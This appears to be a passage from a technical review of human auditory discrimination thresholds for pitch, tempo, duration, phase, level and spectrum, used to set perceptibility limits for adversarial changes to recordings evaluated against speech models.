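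In a 16-trial ABX test, a listener who guesses has a 0.038 probability of getting 12 or more right. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, and 12 is the lowest score that counts as evidence that the listener heard a difference. But a listener who hears the difference faintly, and is right 60% of the time in the long run, scores 12 or more in only about 17% of tests. In the other 83%, the experimenter finds no significant difference even though the listener can hear one. Leventhal gave these figures, along with figures for longer tests, in a letter to the hi-fi magazine Stereophile.

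| Trials | Right answers needed | Guesser passes | 60% listener fails | 70% listener fails | 80% listener fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 3.8% | 83% | 55% | 20% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.3% | 66% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 59 | 4.4% | 38% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |

A listener who answers 60% of trials correctly would still fail a 100-trial test more than a third of the time. It would take roughly 160 trials for this listener to pass four times out of five. Lowering the pass mark reduces the number of trials needed, but it also lets more guessers pass. Leventhal calculated in Stereophile that with a pass mark of 9 out of 16, the 60% listener would fail only 28% of the time, but a guesser would pass 40% of the time.

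A listener who scores 60% in an ABX test has a d′ of 1. In a two-interval test of the same two sounds, that listener would answer correctly 76% of the time and would get at least 12 of 16 trials right in about two-thirds of tests. Using ABX instead of a two-interval test can therefore make an audible change appear inaudible.

Defenders of ABX tests had two replies. One, also printed in Stereophile, was that 16 trials are enough if the listener is right about 90% of the time. This is correct, since such a listener fails the test only 1.7% of the time, but listeners do not hear changes near the threshold that reliably. The other was that a listener can switch between A, B and X as often as he likes, and may make over 1,000 comparisons before giving 16 answers. Leventhal responded in Stereophile, correctly, that the statistics depend on the number of answers, which is still 16. Replaying the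 sounds may well make the test more sensitive, though, by raising a listener's true rate of correct answers from 60% to something higher.

A better way to report a negative result is to give the highest true rate of correct answers that is consistent with the listener's score. A listener who gets 8 out of 16 right, the score expected from guessing, could have a true rate as high as 72% at 95% confidence. That is slightly above the rate at which a two-down, one-up staircase places its threshold, so this score cannot rule out a change that psychologists would call just noticeable.

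Adding more listeners helps less if the experimenter pools their answers, because listeners who are guessing can mask one who hears the change. Suppose that 20 people do 16 trials each, and that one of them is right 90% of the time while the other 19 guess. Together they would average about 166 right answers out of 320, short of the 176 needed for significance, so the experimenter would usually conclude that nobody hears the change.

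Scoring each listener separately can reveal one who hears the difference, but it also produces false alarms. If all 20 listeners were guessing, there would be a 54% chance that at least one got 12 or more right. The experimenter therefore has to retest the best scorers and count only their new answers.

### Whose threshold to use

Thresholds vary greatly between listeners, and can differ more between groups of listeners than between tasks. Bidelman and colleagues tested 54 adults on the 220 Hz tones: 18 English-speaking musicians with at least ten years of training, 18 English speakers with little or no training, and 18 native speakers of Cantonese, also with little musical training. Cantonese uses pitch to distinguish words. The English-speaking nonmusicians' average threshold was about 3.5 times as large as those of the musicians and the Cantonese speakers.

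Bidelman and colleagues compared existing groups, so their result does not prove that practice caused the difference. People with good pitch perception may be more likely to take up music. The cause hardly matters for setting a limit. If a designer set the limit at the nonmusicians' average and d′ grew in proportion to the difference in F0, an average musician in the same test would have a d′ of more than 4 and would pick the altered tone almost every time.

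Sensitivity in one task also does not guarantee sensitivity in another. Bidelman and colleagues had the same people compare short melodies in which one note might be out of tune. The Cantonese speakers did better than the nonmusicians when the note was half a semitone off, but no better when it was a quarter of a semitone off. The musicians did well in both cases. A panel chosen for hearing small changes in single tones may therefore not be the best one for speech or for changes in timing.

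Laboratory conditions favour the listener in other ways. Bidelman and colleagues used over-ear headphones at a comfortable level of about 75 dB and told listeners after each trial whether they had been right. Someone hearing a recording through a loudspeaker in a noisy kitchen has none of these advantages and will usually need a larger change to notice it. A threshold measured over good headphones is therefore a cautious limit for sound played in a room. However, noise that was inaudible at the tested level may become audible in a pause if the listener turns up the volume.

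The average threshold adequately describes what a typical person hears, but it is a poor basis for claiming that people can't hear a change, since about half of the listeners will have thresholds below it. Supporting that claim requires the threshold of the most sensitive listeners, measured after practice and in a task that suits them.

The lowest threshold measured in a sample is probably below that listener's true threshold, because every estimate includes some chance error. It also tends to fall as the sample grows, so a study with 100 listeners would produce a tighter limit than one with ten even if the two groups heard equally well. A low percentile, such as the threshold that only one trained listener in ten can beat, is more stable, but estimating it requires more people than most threshold studies include. A tenth of an 18-person group is fewer than two listeners.

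A strict threshold is usually better when the limit is meant to ensure that two recordings deserve the same response from a model. The test will miss some of the model's mistakes if the threshold is too strict, but if it is too loose, a developer whose model fails can object that a person would have heard the difference. That objection could be justified for a task such as judging how hurried a speaker sounds.

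## Thresholds for pitch and timing

Published pitch thresholds run from about 0.1%, for trained listeners comparing steady tones, to about 12%, for ordinary listeners comparing naturally spoken syllables. Someone can therefore usually find a measurement to justify a particular limit on pitch shifts. Timing thresholds cluster more tightly, often near 5%, but "timing" covers changes to the speed of the whole recording, the length of one vowel, the silence between two sounds, and the moment when the voice rises or falls.

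A 1% rise in frequency is about 17 cents (hundredths of a semitone), a 2% rise about 34 and a 7% rise about 117. A 7% fall is 126 cents, so a percentage limit allows a slightly larger pitch change downward than upward. A limit in cents allows the same musical distance in both directions.

### Pure and complex tones

The smallest thresholds come from steady tones, whether pure or complex. A complex tone contains several harmonics, like the sound of a voice or an instrument. In *The mistuning perception test*, listeners heard three quarter-second complex tones, two with an F0 of 330 Hz and one higher, and picked the highest. Their thresholds ranged from 6 to 116 cents, with a median of 24 cents (1.4%). A limit set at the median would be four times the best listener's threshold.

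The same paper cites two earlier results for comparison. Smith and colleagues found a median threshold of about 14.5 cents for pure tones in the same task. Micheyl and colleagues, who used complex tones in a different task, found about 15 cents for listeners without musical training and 2 cents for those with formal training.

The threshold for a complex tone depends on which harmonics the listener can hear. The inner ear splits sound into frequency bands. The lower harmonics of a voice fall into separate bands and are called resolved, while the higher ones share bands and are called unresolved. *Effects of Musical Training and Hearing Loss on Fundamental Frequency Discrimination* treats harmonics 3 to 9 of a 125 Hz tone as resolved and those from the 17th upwards as unresolved. According to *Place and Temporal Cues in Cochlear Implant Pitch and Melody Perception*, thresholds are generally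 lower with resolved harmonics than for pure tones. With only unresolved harmonics, they rise to 2.5–3% (43–51 cents) at 200 Hz.

A pitch shift can still be audible in poor audio. A traditional telephone line removes most of the sound below about 300 Hz, including the fundamental of most voices, but it transmits harmonics 3 to 9 of a 125 Hz voice, which lie between 375 and 1,125 Hz.

### Why thresholds rise for speech

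People need larger changes to notice a pitch shift in a voice. Re, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Preferences for Very Low and Very High Voice Pitch in Humans*, list earlier thresholds of 1–2% for synthetic vowels, 6% (about 101 cents) for spoken vowels and 7% (about 117 cents) for natural sentences. The figure for synthetic vowels probably comes from Flanagan and Saslow's experiments of 1957 and Klatt's of 1973. The figure for sentences most likely comes from *Men's voices as dominance signals* (Puts, Hodges and colleagues, 2007), a study that raised and lowered the pitch of men's recorded voices to test how it affects perceived dominance.

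Re and colleagues' result falls between the extremes. They averaged recordings of 32 men and 32 women into one male and one female voice, each speaking a series of five vowels, and shifted F0 in steps of 2 Hz. Eight students without musical training heard two versions at a time, with the option to replay them, and picked the higher one. The average threshold, defined as the difference at which the students were correct 75% of the time, was 4.1%, or 70 cents.

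Part of the explanation is that the spectrum of a human voice varies more than that of a synthetic vowel, a point Re and colleagues take from Pisanski and Rendall. Length also matters, because pitch moves up and down over a whole sentence, so listeners have to compare two averages instead of two steady pitches.

An experiment with Cantonese speakers supports the idea that the difficulty comes from variation in pitch rather than from the sound being speech. In *Dissociation of tone merger and congenital amusia in Hong Kong Cantonese*, Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2021) gave a recorded syllable a flat pitch and made complex tones with the same pitch. The thresholds of 69 listeners did not differ significantly between the syllable and the tones.

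A 7% limit is risky when the listener has the original, because they can replay one steady vowel from each version, which is much closer to comparing synthetic vowels. A limit of 1–2% is safer for speech, but a recording with held musical notes needs an even lower one.

The most recent measurement for sentences comes from *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism* (He, Tang and Xian, 2026). In a same–different test, they played 20 listeners original and shifted versions of a Mandarin sentence spoken by one man and one woman. They set the threshold where 85% of answers were "different", and got values between 0.28 and 0.40 ERB (equivalent rectangular bandwidth, a unit based on the width of the ear's frequency bands). One ERB is about 46 Hz near 200 Hz, so for a voice at that pitch the thresholds are roughly 7–9%, or 110–155 cents. For a 100 Hz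 voice, where one ERB is about 35 Hz, even the lowest threshold is 10%.

These values are high partly because He and colleagues wanted changes that listeners would clearly notice in a later experiment. Each listener gave 72 answers, one for each combination of 18 sizes of change, two speakers and two properties (F0 and formant spacing), so the data apparently include none of the identical pairs that a same–different test needs.

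A limit at this threshold could be too loose. In the later experiment, a shift of 0.40 ERB changed listeners' ratings of how attractive, aggressive or flirtatious a voice sounded by 1.5 to 1.8 points on a seven-point scale. Re and colleagues found that a 5.6% difference in pitch was enough for men to choose the higher of two women's voices as more feminine 75% of the time. A model that describes the speaker ought to give a different answer after such a shift.

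Thresholds can be higher still. *Prelingually Deaf Children With Cochlear Implants Show Better Perception of Voice Cues* cites an average of 1.95 semitones (11.9%) for listeners with normal hearing, who compared naturally spoken syllables. Adults with cochlear implants needed 9.19 semitones. Both figures would be too high as limits on changes that attentive listeners are supposed to miss.

### Steady and moving pitch

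Zhang and colleagues also compared steady pitch with moving pitch. In one condition, listeners heard two flat pitches, one at 100 Hz and the other higher, and reported their order. In the other, one sound rose and the other fell by the same amount. Listeners needed a larger change for the moving sounds. This is a little surprising because a rising and a falling glide of the same size also start about that far apart, so listeners could have used an equally large difference between the starting pitches alone.

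Shifting a whole voice therefore needs a different limit from reshaping its intonation. A constant shift of 50 cents moves every syllable equally, so it preserves the melody of the sentence. Flattening or exaggerating the melody changes the pitch glides, and the threshold for steady pitch would probably be stricter than necessary for such changes.

Operations that can change words are the exception. Cantonese has six tones, most of them level, and Bidelman and colleagues note that neighbouring tones are only about a semitone (6%) apart. Raising the whole recording by a semitone preserves the distances between tones, but raising a single word by a semitone, which the 7% threshold for sentences would allow, may turn it into a different word.

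Such small distances may help explain why the Cantonese speakers in Bidelman and colleagues' study did as well as the musicians on steady tones. Both groups could also judge whether a pitch rose or fell using shorter tones than the English-speaking nonmusicians needed. Congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty with musical pitch, affects up to 4% of the population. Zhang and colleagues found that 19 Cantonese speakers with amusia had higher thresholds than the other participants.

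*Effects of age on psychophysical measures of auditory temporal processing* found no evidence that age itself affects frequency discrimination for pure tones, although listeners with hearing loss did worse. Chiu, Rakusen and Mattys (2019), in *Cognitive load elevates discrimination thresholds of duration, intensity, and f0*, found that listeners' thresholds for all three properties of a synthetic vowel rose when they did another task at the same time.

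People may also react to very small changes in their own voices. In *Adaptation to pitch-altered feedback is independent of one's own voice pitch sensitivity*, Scheerer and Jones had people hold a vowel while the pitch of the voice they heard back briefly dropped. A drop of 10 cents (0.6%) was enough to make them adjust their pitch. This result would matter only for an attack that alters live speech and plays it back to the speaker.

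### The tempo of a whole recording

Tempo thresholds are roughly proportional to the starting speed. Stifelman (1994), in *A Study of Rate Discrimination of Time-Compressed Speech*, measured them to design a speed control for recorded speech. Thirteen listeners heard pairs of versions of the phrase "Human Factors Engineering", produced by software meant to leave the pitch unchanged, and said whether the second was faster or slower than the first. On average, they needed a change of 0.053 times normal speed when starting at normal speed, 0.079 at 1.5 times normal speed and 0.133 at double speed, or 5.3%, 5.3% and 6.7% of the starting speed. The threshold at normal speed is close to the 5% that Quené later found.

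Stifelman's evidence that tempo departs from Weber's law, a rise in the percentage threshold at double speed, is weak. Weber's law predicts a threshold of about 0.106 at that speed. The measured threshold was 0.133, but the difference is small compared with the variation between listeners, which had a standard deviation of 0.057. Stifelman's significance test showed only that the three absolute thresholds differed, which Weber's law also predicts.

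A limit on tempo should be set as a percentage of the speed at which the person is already listening. Someone playing a podcast at 1.5 times normal speed will often miss a change to 1.57, but the same 0.07 change from normal speed is above the average threshold.

A faster version of a phrase is also shorter, so the listeners may have judged length as well as speed. Most said they compared the lengths of vowels, especially the "a" in "Factors". Stifelman suggested separating the effects of length and speed by varying the length of the excerpts at random. That experiment would be useful to psychologists, but it isn't needed to set a limit on adversarial audio, because anyone who compares an altered recording with the original can use its length too.

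Time-stretched speech differs slightly from naturally fast speech. Stifelman reports Grosjean's observation that when people change their speaking rate, they also change the number of pauses, whereas software keeps every pause and changes only its length. A listener might therefore find time-stretched speech odd even without hearing the original. The thresholds above don't cover this because they come from comparisons between two versions.

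### The length of one sound or gap

Stretching a single vowel leaves the overall tempo almost unchanged, so it needs its own threshold. Stifelman reviews several duration thresholds. For tones and other non-speech sounds lasting 30 to 300 milliseconds, older studies found thresholds of 10 to 40 milliseconds. Fujisaki and colleagues found thresholds of 7.6 to 23.1 milliseconds for 500 Hz tones lasting 50 to 300 milliseconds. For synthetic speech sounds lasting 200 milliseconds, they found thresholds of 7.1 to 16 milliseconds (about 4–8%), depending on the kind of sound and whether it was in a word or a sentence. Nooteboom and Doodeman found an average threshold of 5 milliseconds (5.6%) for a 90-millisecond vowel in a spoken sentence.

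Speech thus seems to make small changes in duration easier to hear, the reverse of its effect on pitch. The single-vowel threshold also agrees well with the one for tempo, because speeding up a recording by 5% shortens a 90-millisecond vowel by a little over 4 milliseconds. But a limit on average tempo would still let an attacker lengthen one vowel by 20 milliseconds and shorten the next by the same amount. If the transformation can vary over time, the limit has to apply to each sound.

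Lehiste found that listeners may hear a stretch of speech as longer than it is when its pitch changes, so an operation that alters both intonation and duration could be easier to notice than the separate thresholds for pitch and duration suggest.

Ungan and Yagcioglu's gap threshold of about 11 milliseconds comes from regular clicks 200 milliseconds apart, and their listeners heard each new gap several times in a row. The threshold for a pause in a sentence is probably larger, because the pause occurs only once and speakers vary their pauses anyway. The click threshold doesn't apply to a new silence cut into the middle of a vowel, because the listener only has to notice that the sound stopped. A designer should leave such cuts out of the set until somebody has measured their threshold in speech.

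### The alignment of pitch with syllables

In some languages, the timing of a pitch change determines which word people hear. Gjersøe and Remijsen (2023), in *Perceptual Sensitivity to Tonal Alignment in Nuer*, tested this with 30 speakers of Nuer, a tone language of South Sudan and Ethiopia. They altered recorded sentences so that a fall in pitch of about five semitones began between 120 milliseconds before and 30 milliseconds after the start of a vowel. One of the test sentences means "Look at the grass!" when the fall is early and "Look at the sheep dung!" when it is later.

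On average, delaying the fall in pitch by 19 milliseconds raised the share of answers for the second of two words from 25% to 75%. For a word with a short vowel, a delay of 13 milliseconds was enough. Gjersøe and Remijsen calculate a threshold of 22 milliseconds for Mandarin from an earlier experiment. They also cite a survey that found a threshold of at least 50 milliseconds in most studies of tone and intonation, and they treat this as an estimate for non-tonal languages. They cite a Dutch result of 70 milliseconds as well. The threshold for Norwegian, which makes limited use of tone, was above 70 milliseconds.

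These figures are not directly comparable with the tempo thresholds. Gjersøe and Remijsen defined the threshold as the whole distance between the 25% and 75% points, while Stifelman used half that distance. By Stifelman's definition, the Nuer threshold would be about 9 milliseconds. Listeners in the Nuer study also named a word instead of comparing two recordings, so they might have heard smaller shifts that did not change the word.

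Shifting the pitch of a whole recording doesn't affect how pitch movements align with syllables, and a 5% change of tempo barely does. An operation that can delay the pitch contour relative to the words needs a limit on that delay. In a tone language, the limit should be well below 19 milliseconds, since some recordings will already be close to the boundary between two words, and even a small delay could then change the correct transcript.

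### Artefacts of the software

Pitch and tempo software leaves audible traces that depend on how it works. Re and colleagues used pitch-synchronous overlap-add (PSOLA), as did Gjersøe and Remijsen. This method cuts a voice into short overlapping pieces, one for each cycle of the vocal folds. It moves the pieces closer together to raise the pitch or further apart to lower it, then repeats or drops pieces to restore the original length. Stifelman sped up speech with a method that slides pieces of the recording over one another to find where their waveforms best match, then blends them.

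Both methods work well on a clear, steady vowel. Joins between mismatched waveforms can click or sound rough. A creaky voice has no regular cycles to cut at, and repeating a piece of a hissing "s" can make it buzz. How audible the processing is therefore depends on the recording as well as the size of the change.

Playing the samples faster doesn't require joining segments of audio, but it changes pitch and tempo together. A recording played 5% faster is also 84 cents higher, and its spectral envelope moves up too. The speed change must therefore stay within the limits for tempo, pitch and spectral envelope.

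Artefacts can distort a threshold. In Stifelman's study, some listeners judged speed by pitch changes they noticed in the fastest and slowest versions, although the software was meant to preserve pitch. The recording was also coarse by modern standards, at 7,400 8-bit samples a second, and this may have masked subtler artefacts.

A control recording, which is the original passed through the same software with its pitch and tempo unchanged, separates the artefacts from the intended change if listeners make three comparisons:

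- Original against control: any difference they hear comes from the software.
- Control against altered version: the processing is similar in both, so the difference comes mainly from the change in pitch or tempo.
- Original against altered version: both contribute.

Stifelman made the second comparison by passing the normal-speed phrase through the software at a factor of 1.0. This equalises any constant noise the software adds, but not the joins, because at that factor the software cuts or repeats little. A stricter control would raise the pitch by the amount under test and then lower it again, which restores the original pitch but keeps the artefacts. This control probably exaggerates the artefacts, because the recording goes through the software twice.

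If listeners can pick out a version shifted by 40 cents 71% of the time, and the control equally often, the shift may have contributed nothing, and reducing it to 20 cents may not make the alteration any harder to hear. If they are only guessing with the control, the pitch shift explains the result. He and colleagues describe no such control, so some of their listeners may have been responding to the software's processing rather than the pitch shift, in which case the threshold for pitch alone would be even higher than the one they report. This was less of a problem for Re and colleagues, because nearly all their comparisons were between two processed voices.

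People may notice a shift made with a worse pitch shifter even if it falls below a threshold measured with a good one, so a limit should specify the software as well as the size of the change.

### Measured values

The detection rates behind these thresholds vary, so small differences between rows mean little. Conversions to cents are rounded.

| Change | Sound, task and listeners | Threshold | Source |
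|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Pure tones, pick the highest of three | median 14.5 cents (0.8%) | Smith and colleagues, cited in *The mistuning perception test* |
| Pitch | Complex tones at 330 Hz, pick the highest of three | median 24 cents (1.4%); range 6–116 cents | *The mistuning perception test* |
| Pitch | Complex tones, untrained and trained listeners | about 15 and 2 cents (0.9% and 0.1%) | Micheyl and colleagues, cited in *The mistuning perception test* |
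| Pitch | Complex tones at 200 Hz, unresolved harmonics only | 2.5–3% (43–51 cents) | *Place and Temporal Cues in Cochlear Implant Pitch and Melody Perception* |
| Pitch | Synthetic vowels | 1–2% (17–34 cents) | earlier studies, cited by Re and colleagues |
| Pitch | Series of five vowels, pick the higher; 8 students | 4.1% (70 cents) | Re and colleagues |
| Pitch | Spoken vowels | 6% (101 cents) | earlier study, cited by Re and colleagues |
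| Pitch | Natural sentences | 7% (117 cents) | earlier study, cited by Re and colleagues |
| Pitch | Mandarin sentence, same–different; 20 listeners | 0.28–0.40 ERB (about 7–9%, or 110–155 cents, for a 200 Hz voice) | He and colleagues |
| Pitch | Natural syllables; normal hearing | 11.9% (195 cents) | earlier study, cited in *Prelingually Deaf Children With Cochlear Implants Show Better Perception of Voice Cues* |
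| Tempo | One phrase at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 times normal speed, faster or slower; 13 listeners | 5.3%, 5.3% and 6.7% | Stifelman |
| Length of a sound | 500 Hz tones of 50–300 ms | 7.6–23.1 ms | Fujisaki and colleagues, cited by Stifelman |
| Length of a sound | Synthetic speech sounds of 200 ms | 7.1–16 ms (4–8%) | Fujisaki and colleagues, cited by Stifelman |
| Length of a sound | 90 ms vowel in a spoken sentence | 5 ms (5.6%) | Nooteboom and Doodeman, cited by Stifelman |
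| Gap | 200 ms between regular clicks; 10 listeners | 11 ms (5.4%) | Ungan and Yagcioglu |
| Pitch alignment | Nuer sentences, name the word; 30 native speakers | 19 ms | Gjersøe and Remijsen |
| Pitch alignment | Mandarin, name the word; native speakers | 22 ms | earlier study, cited by Gjersøe and Remijsen |
| Pitch alignment | Non-tonal languages | at least 50 ms | survey, cited by Gjersøe and Remijsen |

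## Thresholds for phase, level and spectrum

Listeners can miss a very large change in a recording's phase but notice when one part of the spectrum arrives less than a millisecond early or late. Limits on phase are therefore better set in milliseconds than in degrees. Thresholds for level and spectrum are a few decibels or a few per cent. Like pitch thresholds, they tend to be lower for steady laboratory sounds than for sentences.

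### Delays and sign flips

Delaying a recording by t seconds shifts the phase of a component at frequency f by −360 · f · t degrees. A one-second delay shifts a 1,000 Hz component by 360,000 degrees, or a thousand full cycles, and a 1,001 Hz component by one cycle more. The delay is inaudible because every component moves by the same amount of time, so the waveform keeps its shape. Limiting an attacker to phase shifts of 90 degrees, for example, would rule out this harmless change.

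Flipping the sign of every sample shifts every component by 180 degrees. This requires an additive perturbation twice as large as the recording, but most listeners hear no difference. However, *On the Audibility of All-Pass Phase in Electroacoustical Transfer Functions* (Møller, Minnaar and colleagues, 2007) cites several experiments in which a sign flip changed the timbre of a sound.

Group delay depends only on how fast the phase changes with frequency. A constant delay gives the same group delay at every frequency, and a sign flip gives zero group delay. Limiting the difference in group delay between frequencies therefore allows both changes without listing them as exceptions.

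Both changes have to be the same in each ear to go unnoticed. When Møller and colleagues filtered only one headphone channel, the sound seemed to move sideways once the delay at low frequencies exceeded about 35 microseconds. In a stereo recording with 16,000 samples a second, shifting one channel by a single sample (62.5 microseconds) exceeds that. The phase limit for stereo should therefore require the same change in both channels.

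### All-pass filters

To measure a threshold for phase, experimenters need to alter the phase without altering the level, because listeners would hear the change in level. An all-pass filter does this. The kind in most of these experiments has two settings, a centre frequency ω₀ (in radians per second) and a number Q that determines how narrow a region it affects. It multiplies the component at frequency ω by

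H = (a − jb) / (a + jb), where a = ω₀² − ω², b = ω · ω₀/Q and j = √−1.

The top and bottom of this fraction have the same magnitude, √(a² + b²), so H always has a magnitude of 1 and the filter changes only the phase of each component. The phase shift is close to zero far below the centre frequency, reaches −180 degrees at the centre and approaches −360 degrees far above it. With a higher Q, most of this change happens within a narrower band, so the group delay there is longer, peaking at about 4Q/ω₀. A filter centred on 1,000 Hz (ω₀ = 6,283) with a Q of 2.5 delays the energy near 1,000 Hz by about 1.6 milliseconds.

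A click at the input produces a click followed by a short tone at the centre frequency, which listeners hear as ringing. The tone decays exponentially, with a time constant equal to half the peak group delay. For a peak group delay of 1.6 milliseconds, the tone fades to 1% of its initial strength in about 3.7 milliseconds.

Peak group delay only partly determines what people hear. Raising Q makes the ringing longer but quieter, and Møller and colleagues found in pilot tests that the filter became inaudible again at very high values. They also describe an experiment by Deer and colleagues in which listeners could distinguish four 1-millisecond filters in a row from a single 4-millisecond filter. Both had the same peak delay, but the four filters delayed a wider band of frequencies. A limit in milliseconds should therefore also specify the type of filter.

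### How much group delay people can hear

Green's 1973 experiment is the usual source for a threshold of about 2 milliseconds. As Møller and colleagues explain, his listeners compared two clicks that had both passed through all-pass filters. One click had a peak group delay of 1.6, 3.2 or 6.4 milliseconds, and Green measured how much the other's had to differ for listeners to tell them apart. The threshold ranged from 0.69 to 4.46 milliseconds depending on the sounds, and averaged about 2. Because both clicks were filtered, this average isn't the threshold for telling a filtered click from an unfiltered one.

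Flanagan, Moore and Stone (2005) compared filtered clicks with unfiltered ones in *Discrimination of Group Delay in Clicklike Signals Presented via Headphones and Loudspeakers*. Over headphones, the group-delay threshold was about 1.6 milliseconds whether the delay was centred on 1, 2 or 4 kHz. Listening with one ear or two made no significant difference.

Møller and colleagues found the same threshold by a different method. Eight listeners with normal hearing heard an unfiltered impulse and then a filtered one, and adjusted the filter's Q until they could just hear a difference. The average threshold was 1.6 milliseconds, at five centre frequencies from 1 to 12 kHz. Because each listener decided what counted as "just audible", a forced-choice test might give a lower figure. The listeners were also untrained, and Blauert and Laws had earlier shown that training can lower the threshold considerably.

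These results are a good reason to state the limit in milliseconds rather than as Q. A limit of 1.6 milliseconds corresponds to a Q of about 2.5 at 1 kHz and 30 at 12 kHz, so no single Q would suit both frequencies.

Older experiments found higher thresholds below 1 kHz. Jensen and Møller, who tested only themselves, reported thresholds of 2.3 milliseconds at 500 Hz and 4.7 milliseconds at 250 Hz. Møller and colleagues suggest that low-frequency ringing must last a certain number of cycles before people hear it. A designer might reasonably want to allow longer delays at low frequencies.

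More recent work suggests that this is unwise. Liski, Mäkivirta and Välimäki (2021), in *Audibility of Group-Delay Equalization*, tested delays centred on five frequencies from 500 Hz to 4 kHz. An ordinary all-pass filter also slightly delays everything below its centre frequency. They cancelled this extra delay by running a second filter backwards in time, leaving a single peak in the group delay. They could also make the peak negative, so that one band arrived early.

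Their lowest thresholds came from a pink impulse, a click with more low-frequency energy than an ordinary one. These were −0.56 milliseconds for energy that arrived early and +0.64 milliseconds for energy that arrived late. For both the pink impulse and the ordinary click, the threshold varied little with frequency, even at 500 Hz.

Liski and colleagues called their procedure an ABX test, but it was easier than usual because one sound was always labelled "Reference" and listeners knew it was the original. They used results from twelve people, eight of whom took the test twice, which gave 20 answers for each delay. At a true rate of 75% correct, the standard error on 20 answers is about 10 percentage points. They tested the clicks at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 milliseconds and fitted a curve to the results, adding two artificial points to fix its ends. The thresholds probably lie between 0.5 and 1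 millisecond, but their second decimal place means little.

Liski and colleagues suggest that the extra low-frequency delay may have raised the older thresholds. Their own second filter may also have made the change easier to hear, since it moves a little energy to the other side of the click. Listeners still heard differences well below 1.6 milliseconds. *Audibility of Loudspeaker Group-Delay Characteristics* (2018), by the same three researchers, had concluded from a test with five people that delays under 1 millisecond were inaudible between 300 Hz and 1 kHz. The later experiment is the better guide because it used more listeners and varied the delay systematically.

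A limit of ±0.5 milliseconds is sensible for recordings that might contain clicks. A change of that size isn't strictly inaudible, because it is only slightly below the size at which listeners were correct 75% of the time.

### Why clicks and headphones reveal more

Filter ringing is easier to hear on a click, which is brief and surrounded by silence, than in most speech and music, which continue during the ringing and mask it.

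In 2021, Liski and colleagues also tested a recording of castanets and a synthetic hi-hat, a noise burst that faded by 60 decibels in about 80 milliseconds. The thresholds for late energy rose to between 1.5 and 4.5 milliseconds, because the fading sound hid it. The thresholds for early energy were between 1.0 and 2.3 milliseconds. Early energy falls in the near-silence before the sound starts, and a sound hides what precedes it less effectively than what follows it. Møller and colleagues found a similar difference with impulses. When they reversed the filter in time, so that the ringing came first, the threshold fell from 1.6 to 1.2 milliseconds.

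None of these experiments gives a threshold in milliseconds for speech. According to Møller and colleagues, Lee's listeners couldn't detect up to six all-pass filters in a row on speech, music or jangling keys. Lipshitz and colleagues found audible effects with natural sounds, but they were weaker than with artificial sounds. The threshold for most speech is therefore likely well above 1.6 milliseconds.

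Some consonants may be an exception. A "t" or "k" in the middle of a phrase usually begins with a short silence while the tongue blocks the air, and then a sharp burst follows. In a clean recording, energy arriving before the burst would fall into this silence. A limit based on continuous vowels could therefore be too loose for these consonants, particularly for negative delays.

Room reflections arrive a few milliseconds after the direct sound and mask the ringing, so listeners hear it more easily over headphones than over loudspeakers. Flanagan and colleagues found that the threshold for clicks was only slightly higher over loudspeakers than over headphones in a room with little reverberation. It was higher still in a reverberant room, especially for delays at lower frequencies.

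### Overall level

Thresholds for level are about 1 to 2 decibels. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises*, measured them to find out how much an audiologist must adjust a hearing aid before its wearer notices. They tested 38 people with hearing loss, whose median age was 63.5. The listeners heard pairs of half-second noise bursts with the average spectrum of speech, amplified to suit each person's hearing, and judged whether the two bursts were the same or different. The median threshold, at a d′ of 1, was 1.5 decibels, an increase of about 19% in amplitude.

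Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer repeated the experiment with short spoken sentences in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* (2019). Their 41 listeners, who also had hearing loss, needed a gain increase of 2.0 decibels to notice a difference. The middle half of the group had thresholds between 1.5 and 2.7 decibels.

People with normal hearing can detect somewhat smaller changes in level. Textbook thresholds for steady broadband noise are usually between 0.5 and 1 decibel, so many of these listeners would hear a change at the 1.5-decibel limit in a direct comparison.

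Raising a recording's level by just 1 decibel, which is close to the smallest change that people can detect, requires an additive perturbation with 12% of the recording's amplitude, or −18 decibels on the scale that Carlini and Wagner used for their attack. That is more than four times as large as their average perturbation.

A listener who has only the altered recording can't judge its level as precisely, because loudness also depends on the volume control and the distance to the loudspeaker. A 1-decibel level limit is therefore useful mainly when someone can compare the original and altered recordings at the same volume setting.

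### Gain in one frequency band

Equalisation changes the level in some frequency bands but not others, like the bass and treble controls on a stereo. In the experiment with noise, Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer raised the level in one of six bands at a time. The median threshold was 2.8 decibels for the bands from 500 Hz upwards and 4.5 decibels for the lowest band, around and below 250 Hz. An increase of about 5 decibels gave a d′ of 2, which corresponds to 92% correct in a two-interval test.

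Surprisingly, listeners with greater average hearing loss did not have reliably higher thresholds, probably because the amplification compensated for their loss. Thresholds were linked to hearing at the same frequency only in the highest band.

Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer also cite two experiments that included people with normal hearing. Moore and colleagues tested three trained listeners on peaks in broadband noise and found thresholds of 2.1 decibels at 1 kHz and 2.5 decibels at 8 kHz. Turner and Holte raised one peak in the spectrum of a vowel, and their five listeners with normal hearing had a threshold of 4 or 5 decibels (Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer give both figures).

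Most of the disagreement disappears when the thresholds are converted to the same d′. Moore and colleagues used a two-interval task, so their thresholds correspond to a d′ of about 0.77. Turner and Holte gave listeners four alternatives, so their threshold corresponds to a d′ of about 1.52. If d′ is proportional to the increase in decibels, a d′ of 1 requires 2.7 to 3.2 decibels in Moore and colleagues' experiment and 2.6 to 3.3 in Turner and Holte's. The figure of 2.8 decibels for listeners with hearing loss is within both ranges, so it is a reasonable estimate for people with normal hearing too. However, eight people are far too few to find the most sensitive listeners.

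All these thresholds are for increases. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer tried to measure decreases in a pilot study, but had to discard 21% of the results because listeners found the task too difficult. Earlier research also suggests that people are worse at hearing a dip than a peak, so using the same limits for decreases is probably cautious.

### Comparing levels across frequency

A listener could detect a boost at 1 kHz by remembering how loud that band was in the previous sound. But people also compare the levels of different frequencies within the same sound, which psychologists call profile analysis. To study this ability, experimenters randomly change the overall level between the sounds in a trial. If they boost the 1 kHz band by 3 decibels but play the whole sound 6 decibels more quietly, the band is 3 decibels quieter than in the original, and the listener can identify the boost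 only by comparing the band with neighbouring frequencies.

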